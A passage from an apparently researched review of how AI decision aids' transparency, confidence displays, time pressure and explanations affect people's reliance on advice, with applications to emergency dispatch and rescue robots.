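|---|---|---|
| Recommended vehicle | Shown | Shown |
| Importance the aid gave to each value | Shown by the height of a table row | Shown by the height of a table row |
| Vehicle the aid rated better on each value | Not shown | Marked in the table and outlined in green on a bar graph |
| Conditions the aid took into account | Not shown | Symbols above the bars |
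| Amount added or subtracted for each condition | Not shown | A number beside the symbol |
| The aid's final figure for each value | Not shown | A number in the bar |

In the three-level model of Chen and colleagues, the low screen roughly covers level 1 and the high screen covers all three levels.

The extra information can expose a wrong recommendation, as in this example with invented numbers. Arrival time carries 80% of the weight, so the faster vehicle is the right choice. The map lists the blue vehicle at 20 minutes and the purple one at 24, but rain on the blue vehicle's route adds 8 minutes. Blue would therefore take 28 minutes, making purple the better choice. The software recommends blue because it left out the rain.

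1. On the low screen, the student sees that blue is Plan A and that arrival time has the tallest row in the table. Both look reasonable. She will catch the mistake only if she works out the two arrival times from the map.
2. On the high screen, the bar for blue's arrival time reads 20 and has a green border, but there is no rain symbol above it. The map has a rain symbol on blue's path. Once she notices the difference, she can add 8 to 20, see that purple is faster, and choose Plan B.

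A mistake by the software didn't always make its advice wrong. In a tenth of the trials where the advice was right, the software made a mistake that didn't change which vehicle was best. Even so, a student who rejected the advice whenever she saw a mistake would have been right about 92% of the time.

### More right advice accepted, but hardly any more wrong advice rejected

These are the averages for the 64 students who saw no confidence display. The row for correct decisions is calculated from the two rows above it.

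| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 28% | 27% |
| Correct decisions | 81.8% | 86.5% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.56 | 4.31 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.58 |

Students made nearly five more correct decisions per 100 with the high screen. Almost all of the gain came from lower under-reliance, and over-reliance barely changed. Students got better at telling right advice from wrong (discrimination, d′, rose from 1.79 to 2.18) and also became more inclined to accept advice in general (bias, c, moved from −0.23 to −0.40). If they had started accepting 91% of the right advice without getting any better at telling right from wrong, signal detection theory predicts that they would also have accepted about 39% of the wrong advice, but they accepted 27%.

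Students became better at telling right advice from wrong but also less wary, and these changes offset each other in the figures for wrong advice. If they had stayed as wary as they were with the low-transparency display, their better discrimination would have cut the share of wrong advice they accepted to about 23%, and they would have accepted 89% of the right advice. They would have made about the same number of correct decisions overall. A dispatch service would prefer that outcome if accepting wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice, but it can't count on a more transparent display to produce it.

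The high-transparency screen showed enough information for students to spot every wrong recommendation, but they still accepted more than a quarter of them. They probably didn't always compare the graph with the map. In an earlier experiment that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite, students learned how reliable the aid was before each block of trials. More transparency then helped them reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid, but not from a highly reliable one. People seem to look for mistakes when they expect them, so they are more likely to miss the rare errors of a reliable system.

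More information did not slow students down or add to their workload, probably because the display also did some of the calculation. Students could read the adjusted arrival time from a bar instead of adding it up.

The gain in accuracy is too small to appear in every study. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more studies with the task, run mainly to see whether people benefit from choosing their own transparency level. Students decided faster with the high-transparency screen than with the low-transparency one, but no more accurately. When the researchers pooled the group's experiments with this task, however, higher transparency improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

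In another version, the group varied how much money depended on each decision and let people check the advice with a calculator, for a fee. When more was at stake, people used the calculator more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. Those who saw more of the aid's reasoning used the calculator less and did not spend extra time on high-stakes decisions, as the others did, but they were no more accurate. Similarly, in a separate experiment, pilots choosing a diversion airport trusted the software more and checked it less when it gave fuller reasons. Reading the reasons seems to have partly replaced independent checking, which saves time but is risky if the display repeats the mistake behind the advice.

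In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information around it, which the trauma-room experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues could not fully do. Extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although people without one seemed to study the information more closely. The researchers had expected it to help most when people had no recommendation. Extra detail may be more useful for testing a proposed answer than for working one out, much as fire commanders test one action at a time by imagining it.

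### Students used the confidence display but gained nothing from it

The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers told them that "highly" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat" meant 60%, and the advice was right at exactly those rates. The table averages the results from both screens, with and without the confidence ratings.

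| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 26% | 36% |
| Time per correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

Students clearly used the display, accepting highly confident advice more often and more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. But overall, they were no more accurate or faster than students without it, and their workload and trust were no different. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had also expected low confidence to prompt students to study the aid's reasoning, which would have made the high screen more useful on those trials, but they found no sign of this.

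Unlike the Swedish dispatchers in the MADLAD trial, the students responded to the labels. This may be because the students knew the percentage behind each label and found out after every round whether the advice had been right.

The display also had little room to improve the students' decisions. By the figures above, they chose correctly in about 88% of the trials where the aid was highly confident and 82% of the others. If they had accepted every highly confident recommendation, they would have been right in 90% of those trials, which would have raised their overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. When the aid was only somewhat confident, their own judgement was far better than its advice, so they had no reason to follow it blindly.

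A confidence display can help more when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested one with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%. Pilots who saw the current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. Some said they rejected all low-confidence advice. This was a good rule because that advice was usually wrong, although it also made them reject some correct advice. If low-confidence advice had been right 60% of the time, the rule would have done more harm than good.

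### Ships, breast scans and used cars

Other laboratory experiments have found no benefit from transparency, or even harm. They tested quite different kinds of information under the same name.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer a simulated ship to avoid a collision. Sixteen seconds into each trial, a decision aid advised turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the students had eight seconds to respond. They had learned a simplified navigation rule, which was to turn right and pass behind the other ship, but a left turn was sometimes better.

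In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid took this rule into account along with safety and efficiency. When the aid correctly advised a left turn, they followed the advice 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study without this explanation. The comparison is weak because the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random and had changed how the aid calculated its advice. The students were also poor at telling good advice from bad, following 72% of correct advice to turn and 68% of incorrect advice. According to the paper's abstract, the explanation improved performance, but according to its general discussion, the ships passed no further apart than before.

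In the second experiment, half of the 56 students also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage. This time the researchers compared randomised groups, and the percentages made no detectable difference.

| Turning advice | Without confidence | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| Wrong advice followed | 51.3% | 60.6% |

The gap in the second row could easily be due to chance (p = .27), because each student received only eight pieces of wrong advice. But it doesn't suggest that the percentages helped anyone spot mistakes.

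The percentages also understated how much the aid's accuracy varied. On the easiest problems, the aid was always right but showed 75–80% confidence. On the hardest, it was right only 59% of the time but showed 65–69%. Students therefore saw a difference of about 10 points when the real difference was 41. The display was also partly redundant, because students could tell something about the difficulty by looking at the ships, and both groups followed the advice less often on harder problems.

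In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) tested a different kind of information, the aid's overall track record. They recruited 645 people online to look for cancers in 200 breast X-rays, 12 of which contained one. For most participants, an aid drew a red box around anything suspicious. Depending on the group, it marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and half the groups knew the percentage. Every version also drew boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy X-rays.

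People who knew the percentage raised more false alarms than people who didn't with the 33% aid (p = .02) and the 67% aid (p = .002), but not with the 83% aid. Both groups missed just as many cancers. Kunar and colleagues suggest that transparency may have made people trust the aid too much, but also say that people may have stopped using an aid they knew was poor.

The second explanation fits better, since the harm appeared only with the two weaker aids. People who knew how weak those aids were raised about as many false alarms as people with no aid, but people who used the 33% aid without knowing its accuracy raised fewer. Someone who hears that an aid finds only a third of cancers may no longer be reassured when a scan has no box. But even with that aid, 141 of the 145 scans without a box were healthy.

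The percentage also didn't tell people how often the aid's boxes were right. Only 10 of its 58 boxes (17%) marked a cancer, close to the share of correct alerts in Copenhagen, yet "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time" makes the boxes sound usually right. Anyone who tells dispatchers how accurate an alert system is should give both the share of real cases it catches and the share of its alerts that are real.

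In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people online whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. About half also saw how much each feature of the car contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

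On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one for 1.0 of the 12 cars, and from a wrong answer to a right one for 0.6, so the AI made their decisions slightly worse overall. People who felt they understood the AI better made more switches of both kinds. They also thought it was more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with more switches from right to wrong. With those beliefs held constant, people who felt they understood the AI better made fewer such switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can act as a persuasive cue, making people more willing to follow the AI without helping them recognize when they should.

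The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomised the explanations, but not how well people felt they understood them, and some people may have said the advice made sense because they had already followed it. The published correlations suggest that people who saw explanations made roughly 0.3 more harmful switches and 0.1 more helpful ones over the 12 cars, but either difference could be due to chance. These results don't establish that feature contributions do harm, but they are a reason to measure both kinds of switch in future trials.

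### Licensed nuclear crews and the pooled evidence

Nuclear-plant operators resemble responders more closely than students do, because they work in trained teams and must act on incomplete information when something goes wrong. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed crews in a full-scale control-room simulator.

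In the first two studies, the displays showed what local automatic devices were doing. These included controllers and interlocks, which block an action until it is safe (for example, they stop a pump from starting while a valve is shut). Crews performed better with the more transparent displays. In the third study, software took over whole operating procedures and separate screens showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not appear again.

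Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution about extending the principle from simple devices to software that acts more like an agent. The studies differed in the type of automation, how much it controlled and how the display was laid out, so any of these could explain the different result. One possible explanation is that a crew can check an interlock's status against the valve and pump readings beside it, but has to keep track of a long procedure to judge whether software is carrying it out correctly.

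Reviews of the wider literature are more favourable. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes experiments in which more transparency helped people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones, and in some, people also responded faster. But results for wrong advice vary. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, also on managing uncrewed vehicles, in which, with more transparency, people rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

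According to Pharmer and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found that transparency improved accuracy and speed and made people depend more on automation. The gain in speed was medium. The size of the gain in accuracy is unclear, because Pharmer and colleagues call it large in one place and small to medium in another.

A pooled average is also a poor guide to the effect of any one display, because the meta-analysis counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm all as transparency. The vehicle and ship experiments suggest that these can have very different effects.

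### Can the person check the advice?

The mixed results may depend on whether people can use the extra information to check a particular recommendation. On the high-transparency vehicle screen, an operator can compare each condition the software counted with the conditions on the map. A missing symbol is evidence that the recommendation may be wrong. The label "highly confident" gives people nothing to compare, and neither does the fact that an aid finds 67% of cancers, since that figure is the same for every scan. Such information can make people more or less willing to accept the advice, but it gives them no new way to tell which recommendations are wrong.

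Feature contributions fall somewhere in between. Suppose software lowers its estimate of a car's price because the car has high mileage. That reason sounds sensible even if the software lowered the price far too much. A buyer who knows the market might notice the error, but other buyers can judge only whether the reason is plausible, and a wrong answer can easily come with a plausible reason. The general rules that Dutch police officers were shown as reasons had the same weakness.

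The X-ray experiments fit this pattern fairly well. Doctors could check the arrows against the image, and the arrows helped more clearly than the heatmaps did.

Checking the advice also has to be easier than solving the problem from scratch. Students with the low screen had every fact they needed, but they could test the advice only by doing the whole calculation. In unaided practice trials, this took about 14 seconds, and they were right about 83% of the time. With the aid and the low screen, they were right about 82% of the time, so they seem to have gained little from the advice except speed. This comparison is rough because the practice trials came first. With the high screen, students could check the advice by comparing a few symbols.

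A recommendation that is hard to check may be worse than none. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues tested navigation displays with eight pilots. A display that suggested a single route significantly worsened the pilots' route decisions. Another showed the set of routes the helicopter could take, which in principle lets a pilot compare a particular route with the alternatives. With only eight pilots, the study offers weak evidence at most.

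Checkability may not explain everything. The explanation was devised after the results were known, and the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and rates of wrong advice. It doesn't explain why some experiments with the same checkable vehicle screen found no gain in accuracy. Even when students could see the mistakes, they accepted 27% of the wrong advice, so being able to check advice doesn't guarantee that people will do so.

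A simple, direct test would be to keep the high-transparency graphs but hide the conditions on the map from half the students. If the graphs help by letting people check the advice, hiding the conditions should remove most of the improvement in d′. If the graphs mainly persuade, students should still accept more of both good and bad advice.

### From students at a screen to responders

The size of the effect probably won't carry over to real emergencies. The students had one task, no interruptions, and every relevant fact on the screen as a number or symbol. They also had about 20 minutes of instruction and 20 practice trials. Over 200 trials they saw about 50 wrong recommendations, and feedback after every decision showed them which ones were wrong. A Copenhagen dispatcher saw about 40 alerts in 16 months, and she may never have found out what was wrong with many of her patients.

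Experience could make the AI's reasoning more or less helpful. An experienced responder has more knowledge to check the advice against, but she is also more likely to have made up her mind before reading any reasons, as many of the trauma clinicians had. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that studies in realistic simulations have generally found that experts perform better with more transparency. They add that experts often supervise automation and step in when needed, instead of accepting or rejecting one proposal at a time, and that designers should be careful where decisions are urgent. Shorter deadlines may leave too little time for even a simple check.

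The principle behind the vehicle screen is easier to apply elsewhere. For example, software might recommend sending ambulance 12 because it can arrive in six minutes. A display could add that the software is 85% confident, or that distance was the main factor. It could also show the route, which crosses a bridge that the dispatcher knows has been closed since noon. Only the route would let her spot the mistake, and she could do so at a glance. The software needs to show the assumption she can check, but it doesn't need to explain how it calculates travel times.

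Responders have fewer such facts for other emergency decisions. A dispatcher who gets a cardiac-arrest alert can't see the patient, so she still has to question the caller, whatever the display shows.

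## Do the benefits of transparency survive time pressure?

Extra transparency seems to stay useful under time pressure, but it doesn't make up for the mistakes that hurrying causes. The most direct evidence comes from Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, in which people did the vehicle-choosing task with either 25 or 12 seconds per decision and either the low- or the high-transparency screen.

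People used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding under the shorter deadline of 12 seconds. They used the advice more accurately with the high-transparency screen, which they also trusted more and found easier to use. But the high-transparency screen did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline.

The 12-second limit was tight. Students in the 2024 experiment had up to 25 seconds and averaged 11 to 12 seconds per correct decision, so a 12-second limit would have cut short many of their slower decisions.

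### Two separate effects or an interaction?

An invented example shows what it means for transparency not to offset time pressure.

| Correct decisions (invented figures) | 25 seconds | 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 82% | 74% |
| High transparency | 87% | 79% |

Transparency adds 5 percentage points at either deadline, and the shorter deadline subtracts 8 points with either screen, so the two effects are separate. If they interacted, the effect of transparency would depend on the deadline. For example, if the bottom-right figure were 85%, transparency would add 11 points under pressure. The short deadline would then subtract only 2 points with the high screen, because transparency would have offset most of the loss. If the figure were 75%, the short deadline would have removed nearly all of transparency's benefit.

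Tatasciore and Loft's findings are closest to the current table. They suggest that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information. This is possible, but hurrying may also have made people worse at reading the map, whichever screen they had.

A modest interaction between transparency and time pressure could also have gone unnoticed. Researchers estimate this interaction by subtracting transparency's effect without time pressure from its effect under time pressure. The random error in the result is twice that in the estimate of transparency's overall effect, so researchers would need about four times as many people to detect an interaction of the same size as that effect.

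*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency in this experiment helped people more by leading them to accept right advice than by leading them to reject wrong advice. People also became more inclined to agree with the advice. An emergency service that worries mainly about hurried staff following bad advice therefore can't expect much protection from a more transparent display.

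### Advice before or after a person's own judgement

People in a hurry tend to stay close to whatever came first, whether that was an AI's prediction or their own decision. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments that differ in when people saw the AI's advice. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the advice after people had made a decision, and those with more time were more willing to switch to it. So a short deadline can increase or reduce reliance on the AI, depending on when the advice arrives.

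*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) varied both the order and the time pressure. In the main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes online prescribing medicine to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and rules for working out which medicine would treat them. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but less suitable one 0.5, and a wrong one 0.

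The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less suitable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so anyone who always followed it would score 0.70. It gave a short reason for each recommendation, which participants could check against the rules. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien, but they could continue after it reached zero. In this table, "bad advice" means a recommendation of either a wrong or a less suitable medicine.

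| | No AI | AI advice first | Own answer first, then AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without clock | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Score with clock | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Seconds per alien without clock | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per alien with clock | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Bad advice followed without clock | – | 41% | 36% |
| Bad advice followed with clock | – | 59% | 44% |

Without time pressure, it made no detectable difference whether people saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than people who answered first, but they also followed more of the bad advice. The two groups' scores were about the same.

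Whether people should see the advice before or after giving their own answer depends on what happens to the patients still waiting. At these speeds, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, while someone who answered first would treat about 22 and score about 17. But the faster person would lose about 8 points through wrong or less suitable treatments, and the slower person about 5. Showing advice first makes sense when a long wait is as bad as a poor decision, but much less so when a wrong treatment can kill.

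Time pressure lowered scores by 0.15 among people working without AI and by only 0.03 among people who saw the AI's advice first. The difference between these losses could be due to chance, because the groups without AI were small. Still, we would expect it, because a recommendation is just as accurate when the person reading it is rushed. A recommendation can also replace some of a person's work, while an explanation usually helps only if its benefit outweighs the time it takes to read.

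Swaroop and colleagues always showed the recommendation and the reason together, so they couldn't tell whether people would have done as well with the recommendation alone. Their task was also a logic puzzle that needed no prior knowledge, while experienced responders rely heavily on what they already know.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. People who started without the clock sped up when it appeared and stayed fast after it was removed. If responders do the same, the habits they form on busy shifts could persist on quiet ones, when they have time to read an explanation.

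Reliance also rose under time pressure in a pathology experiment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that a measure of how far the AI's advice moved people's assessments rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when time was short (p = .017). The study had only 28 participants, and it compared deadlines rather than amounts of explanation. Experiments that vary both time pressure and explanation seem to be rare.

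### When other tasks compete for attention

Dispatchers can also be short of time because they have several tasks at once. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) had 30 people control simulated drones while handling several tasks. An AI system helped with one task by giving alerts and basic explanations. Each person worked at three levels of workload, with the AI-assisted task as either a high or a low priority.

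In a study of 30 people, participants did worse on the AI-assisted task and relied more on the AI as their workload rose, especially when the task had low priority. They also checked fewer of the AI's alerts, although many were false. Their use of the explanations changed significantly with the task's priority but not with workload, though a modest effect of workload could have gone undetected in such a small sample.

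Alami and colleagues describe relying on the alerts as a proper way to offload work. Such reliance is reasonable when a person can't do everything, but the drop in checking is worrying when so many alerts are false. A Copenhagen dispatcher who stopped checking would have sent an emergency response to five false alarms for each real cardiac arrest.

In *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, Alami suggests dealing with part of this problem in training, before the pressure starts. In one experiment, training people by showing them the AI's explanations as they worked could improve performance and calibrate trust as effectively as conventional guided training. This supports the National Academies committee's view that explanations may be most useful for learning about a system. A responder who has learned in training which alerts tend to be false needs to read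 less during a call.

### Seconds spent reading and seconds saved

How long an explanation takes to read depends greatly on its format. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants had no deadline. They gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The analysis covers 283 people, some of whom saw how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction, shown in one of three formats.

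| Format | Time for the final decision, compared with unexplained advice |
|---|---|
| Highlighting in the table of data | 1.9 times as long |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long |
| Written text | 4.0 times as long |

The researchers tested the chart and the text in a later round with a different model, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But text that takes twice as long to read as highlighting is a poor choice for an emergency screen if both contain the same information.

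People spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation in 45% of cases, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation to check whether people were paying attention, and 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with all of them in that case. People therefore seem to read explanations mainly when the AI disagrees with them, which is when a reason can still change their decision.

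Decisions weren't better when people read for longer. Final answers were right 75% of the time when people took less than two seconds and 67% when they took more than 20. Harder cases probably took longer, so this doesn't show that reading longer made decisions worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people were also much slower with the most persuasive explanations, but not meaningfully more accurate.

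An explanation can recover its reading time in two ways. It can save the person from checking something elsewhere, and it can prevent mistakes that would cause longer delays. For an average decision:

net time gained = checking time saved + (reduction in the share of wrong decisions × delay caused by each) − reading time

Consider the dispatcher whose software recommends an ambulance and can also show its route. These figures are invented.

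- Looking at the route takes 6 seconds on every call.
- Without the route, she opens a separate map on 20 calls in 100, for 15 seconds each. That averages 3 seconds per call, which the route display saves.
- Without the route, she sends the wrong ambulance on 4 calls in 100, and with it on 2. Each mistake delays help by four minutes, so the display saves 480 seconds over 100 calls, or 4.8 seconds per call.

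The net gain is 3 + 4.8 − 6, or 1.8 seconds per call. She takes 3 seconds longer to decide on average, but avoiding two long delays in every 100 calls saves more time than that.

If another caller is always waiting, the extra 3 seconds delay both callers, adding 6 seconds of delay in total, while avoiding mistakes still saves 4.8. The display therefore adds a net delay of 1.2 seconds per call. With three callers waiting, the net delay is 7.2 seconds. These figures understate the display's benefit if a mistake also ties up an ambulance that someone else needs. An explanation that is worth reading on a quiet night can therefore be harmful during a flood, when more callers are waiting.

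An explanation still saves time in a busy period if it takes less time to read than the checking it replaces. If the dispatcher could read the route in 2 seconds, she would save a second on every call, however long the queue. The high-transparency vehicle screen also saved time, since students decided about a second faster with it. A paragraph of reasons would usually slow the decision, unless it replaced an even longer search.

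A few seconds matter more to some patients than to others, so a service would need to consider more than average time and make separate calculations for suspected cardiac arrests and for calls that can safely wait.

### Letting people choose how much they see

If the best amount of transparency depends on the situation, one solution is to let the person choose. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two 2025 experiments with the vehicle task, where the advice was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, 73 students previewed each mission for six seconds and then picked the low- or high-transparency screen. In the second, 88 students started with the low-transparency screen and could click to switch to the other. For comparison, all the students also worked with each screen fixed.

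Students chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared without delay. In the second experiment, 21 students never chose it and 12 always did.

Participants had some sense of when they needed high transparency. In the first experiment, they rated the missions where they chose it as harder than the others (5.5 versus 3.9 out of 10). But they chose it about as often when the penalty for a mistake was small as when it was larger.

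Students were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they could choose the screen than when it was fixed. In the first experiment, they accepted 88% of right advice with the low-transparency screen, 92% with the high-transparency one and 91% when they could choose. They also rated the work as more demanding when they had to choose, but they did not in the second experiment, where choosing took a simpler click.

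These experiments were not a very good test of choice. The fixed high screen had no clear advantage in accuracy over the fixed low one, so even students who chose perfectly might have gained little. The time limits were also fairly generous, at 24 and 30 seconds. Under a tighter deadline, choosing might save more time, or people might stop asking for information just when they need it.

Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people asked for more transparency on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all the information in order, and were about as accurate. Dispatchers would probably also benefit from being able to skip explanations, though they may not know when they need one.

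### A robot that adjusts its own transparency

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), Akash, McMahon and other engineers at Purdue University tried to automate the choice. They built a simulated mission in which a person searches 15 buildings as fast as possible. A robot surveys each building first and recommends light or heavy armour. Gunmen are present half the time, and the robot is right 70% of the time. Each choice of armour adds the following time, in seconds:

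| | No gunmen | Gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 | 23, including recovery from injury |
| Heavy armour | 7 | 7 |

At low transparency, the robot reports whether it has detected gunmen and recommends armour. Medium transparency adds a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensors detected. High transparency also adds seven thermal images from inside the building, which the person can inspect.

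The software chooses between these levels using a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when the state that matters is hidden and can only be estimated from observations. The method has four parts.

- **States:** the person's trust is high or low, and so is her workload. The software can't observe either directly.
- **Observations:** whether she agreed with the last recommendation, and how long she took to respond.
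- **Actions:** the new recommendation, whether the last one was right, and the transparency level. The software can choose only the transparency level.
- **Reward:** a penalty for the seconds lost through the choice of armour and the seconds taken to decide.

The reward for each building is:

reward = −[w × armour time + (1 − w) × response time]

The designer sets the weight w. At 0.50, a second of searching or recovery counts the same as a second of deciding. At 0.91 it counts about 10 times as much, and at 0.95, 19 times as much.

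After each building, the software updates the probability that the person is in each state. It then picks the transparency level with the best expected reward, weighting later buildings a little less than the next one. This calculation uses estimates of how each level tends to change trust and workload, which Akash and colleagues derived from 196 people recruited online, who each did one mission at every level.

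When a person has just agreed quickly with correct advice, the software estimates that her trust is high. If the robot then recommends light armour, she may accept without checking, and a mistake would mean the search takes her 23 seconds instead of 7. With w at 0.95, the software shows her the thermal images in this situation if the estimated probability that her trust is high is large enough, but with w at 0.50 it never does, because they take too long to inspect. If the robot recommends heavy armour instead, she needs less information because a mistake adds only 4 seconds.

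Akash and colleagues tested the three weights on another 197 people. Among the fixed levels, high transparency led to the best armour choices but the slowest responses. The adjustable versions fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures, and raising the weight w moved them closer to fixed high. With w at 0.91, people chose armour better but responded more slowly than with fixed medium transparency.

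The system therefore lets a designer choose a compromise between speed and good decisions, but it did not achieve the best speed and the best decisions together. Switching between levels at random might also produce intermediate results. Akash and colleagues did not test this, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the estimates of trust and workload contributed.

"Trust" in the model also differs from what people say about a system. A person with high trust agrees with the robot 98% of the time, and one with low trust disagrees more than 99% of the time, so high trust means almost the same thing as following the robot's advice. The workload estimate has a similar weakness because it depends on response time. A person who takes four seconds because she is studying the thermal images would look overloaded, and the software might then remove them.

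A more serious problem is that the reward can favour ignoring the robot. When the robot reports no gunmen, there is still a 30% chance that they are there. Someone in light armour then loses an average of 9 seconds, while someone in heavy armour always loses 7. A person with no other information should therefore wear heavy armour every time. She would lose 7 seconds per building, compared with 8 if she always followed the robot's advice and 5 if she always knew the truth.

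To do better than 7 seconds, she needs information that helps her tell right advice from wrong, such as the thermal images. But the reward formula assumes that advice is equally likely to be wrong whether she accepts or rejects it. It includes only transparency's effect on her willingness to agree, which corresponds to bias (c), and leaves out discrimination (d′). With discrimination included, the formula might favor showing the images more often.

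Changing the display can also change how people behave. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that they built their model from missions with a fixed level of transparency, while the finished system sometimes switched levels rapidly. In the alien experiment, people under no time pressure followed more bad advice when the AI's help came first on only some puzzles than when it came first on all of them (p = .001). A responder who sees the AI's reasons only occasionally may likewise treat them differently from one who always sees them.

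### Adjusting to the person or to the queue

Some people may benefit from transparency more than others. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) links how well people use the extra information to their attention control, the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions. An emergency service could account for this in training or give some staff a simpler screen.

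The alien experiment also suggests that when the AI shows its advice should depend on the person. People who followed a lot of bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so again in the last ten. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half of participants who followed the most bad advice scored 55% when they saw the AI's advice first and 70% when they answered before seeing it. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. Swaroop and colleagues found this by exploring their data afterwards, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

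Alami proposes adapting the display to workload and task priority. Dispatch software may be able to do this without guessing anyone's state of mind, by using the number of callers waiting and how urgent each call seems. It could show the full route when nobody is waiting and only a warning about the closed bridge when the queue grows. Dispatchers could learn this rule in advance so that a shorter display wouldn't surprise them mid-call. Researchers could test the rule against a fixed short display and a fixed full one during simulated busy and quiet shifts.

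## How do a rescue robot's explanations affect the person working with it?

Software that makes a recommendation has usually finished its task once the responder accepts or rejects it, but a rescue robot keeps moving. Someone searching a building alongside a robot has to know which rooms it has covered, decide which victims to leave to it, notice when it is stuck, and sometimes take over. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* therefore warns against treating work with robots as a simple extension of other work with AI. It adds that as robots become more autonomous, people may become worse at detecting and responding to their failures.

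Researchers use "interdependence" to mean how much each partner needs the other. A robot that can find a victim but not carry him depends on a person to finish the rescue. Explanations might help a robot and its human partner divide the work. If a robot reports that it is moving to room 4, its partner knows where it will be. If it adds that it is going there to pick up an injured man, she can take him off her own list. In Verhagen's terms, the first message discloses information and the second clarifies it.

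Much of the experimental evidence comes from one group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The group's main experiments used volunteers rather than working responders, and the robots were simulated.

### Reporting actions and adding reasons

In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) paired each of 72 people, recruited through university mailing lists and personal contacts, with a simulated robot called RescueBot. Each pair worked online and had ten minutes to search nine areas and bring eight injured victims to a collection point in a set order.

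Each participant did two versions of the task. In one, the person and the robot had four victims each and could work separately. In the other, they shared all eight, and RescueBot had to ask for help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls. Eighteen people worked with each of four robots, which differed only in their messages.

- **Silent:** it sent only its requests for help.
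- **Transparent:** it also reported its actions and what it had found, and made suggestions.
- **Explaining:** it added a reason to each message, such as that a victim was far away and the person could move faster.
- **Adaptive:** it gave most reasons only once, and dropped two routine messages in the last five minutes.

The researchers paused each task twice to measure situation awareness, here meaning how much the person knew about the robot. They asked eight questions, such as where the robot was and what it was doing. They defined reliance as the share of victims whom the person found first but the robot brought in.

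In the table, each value for trust, reliance and team performance is the probability that a random score from that column is higher than a random score from the whole experiment, so 0.5 is average. Team performance combines speed, correct order and the number of victims rescued.

| | Silent | Transparent | Explaining | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Reliance | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
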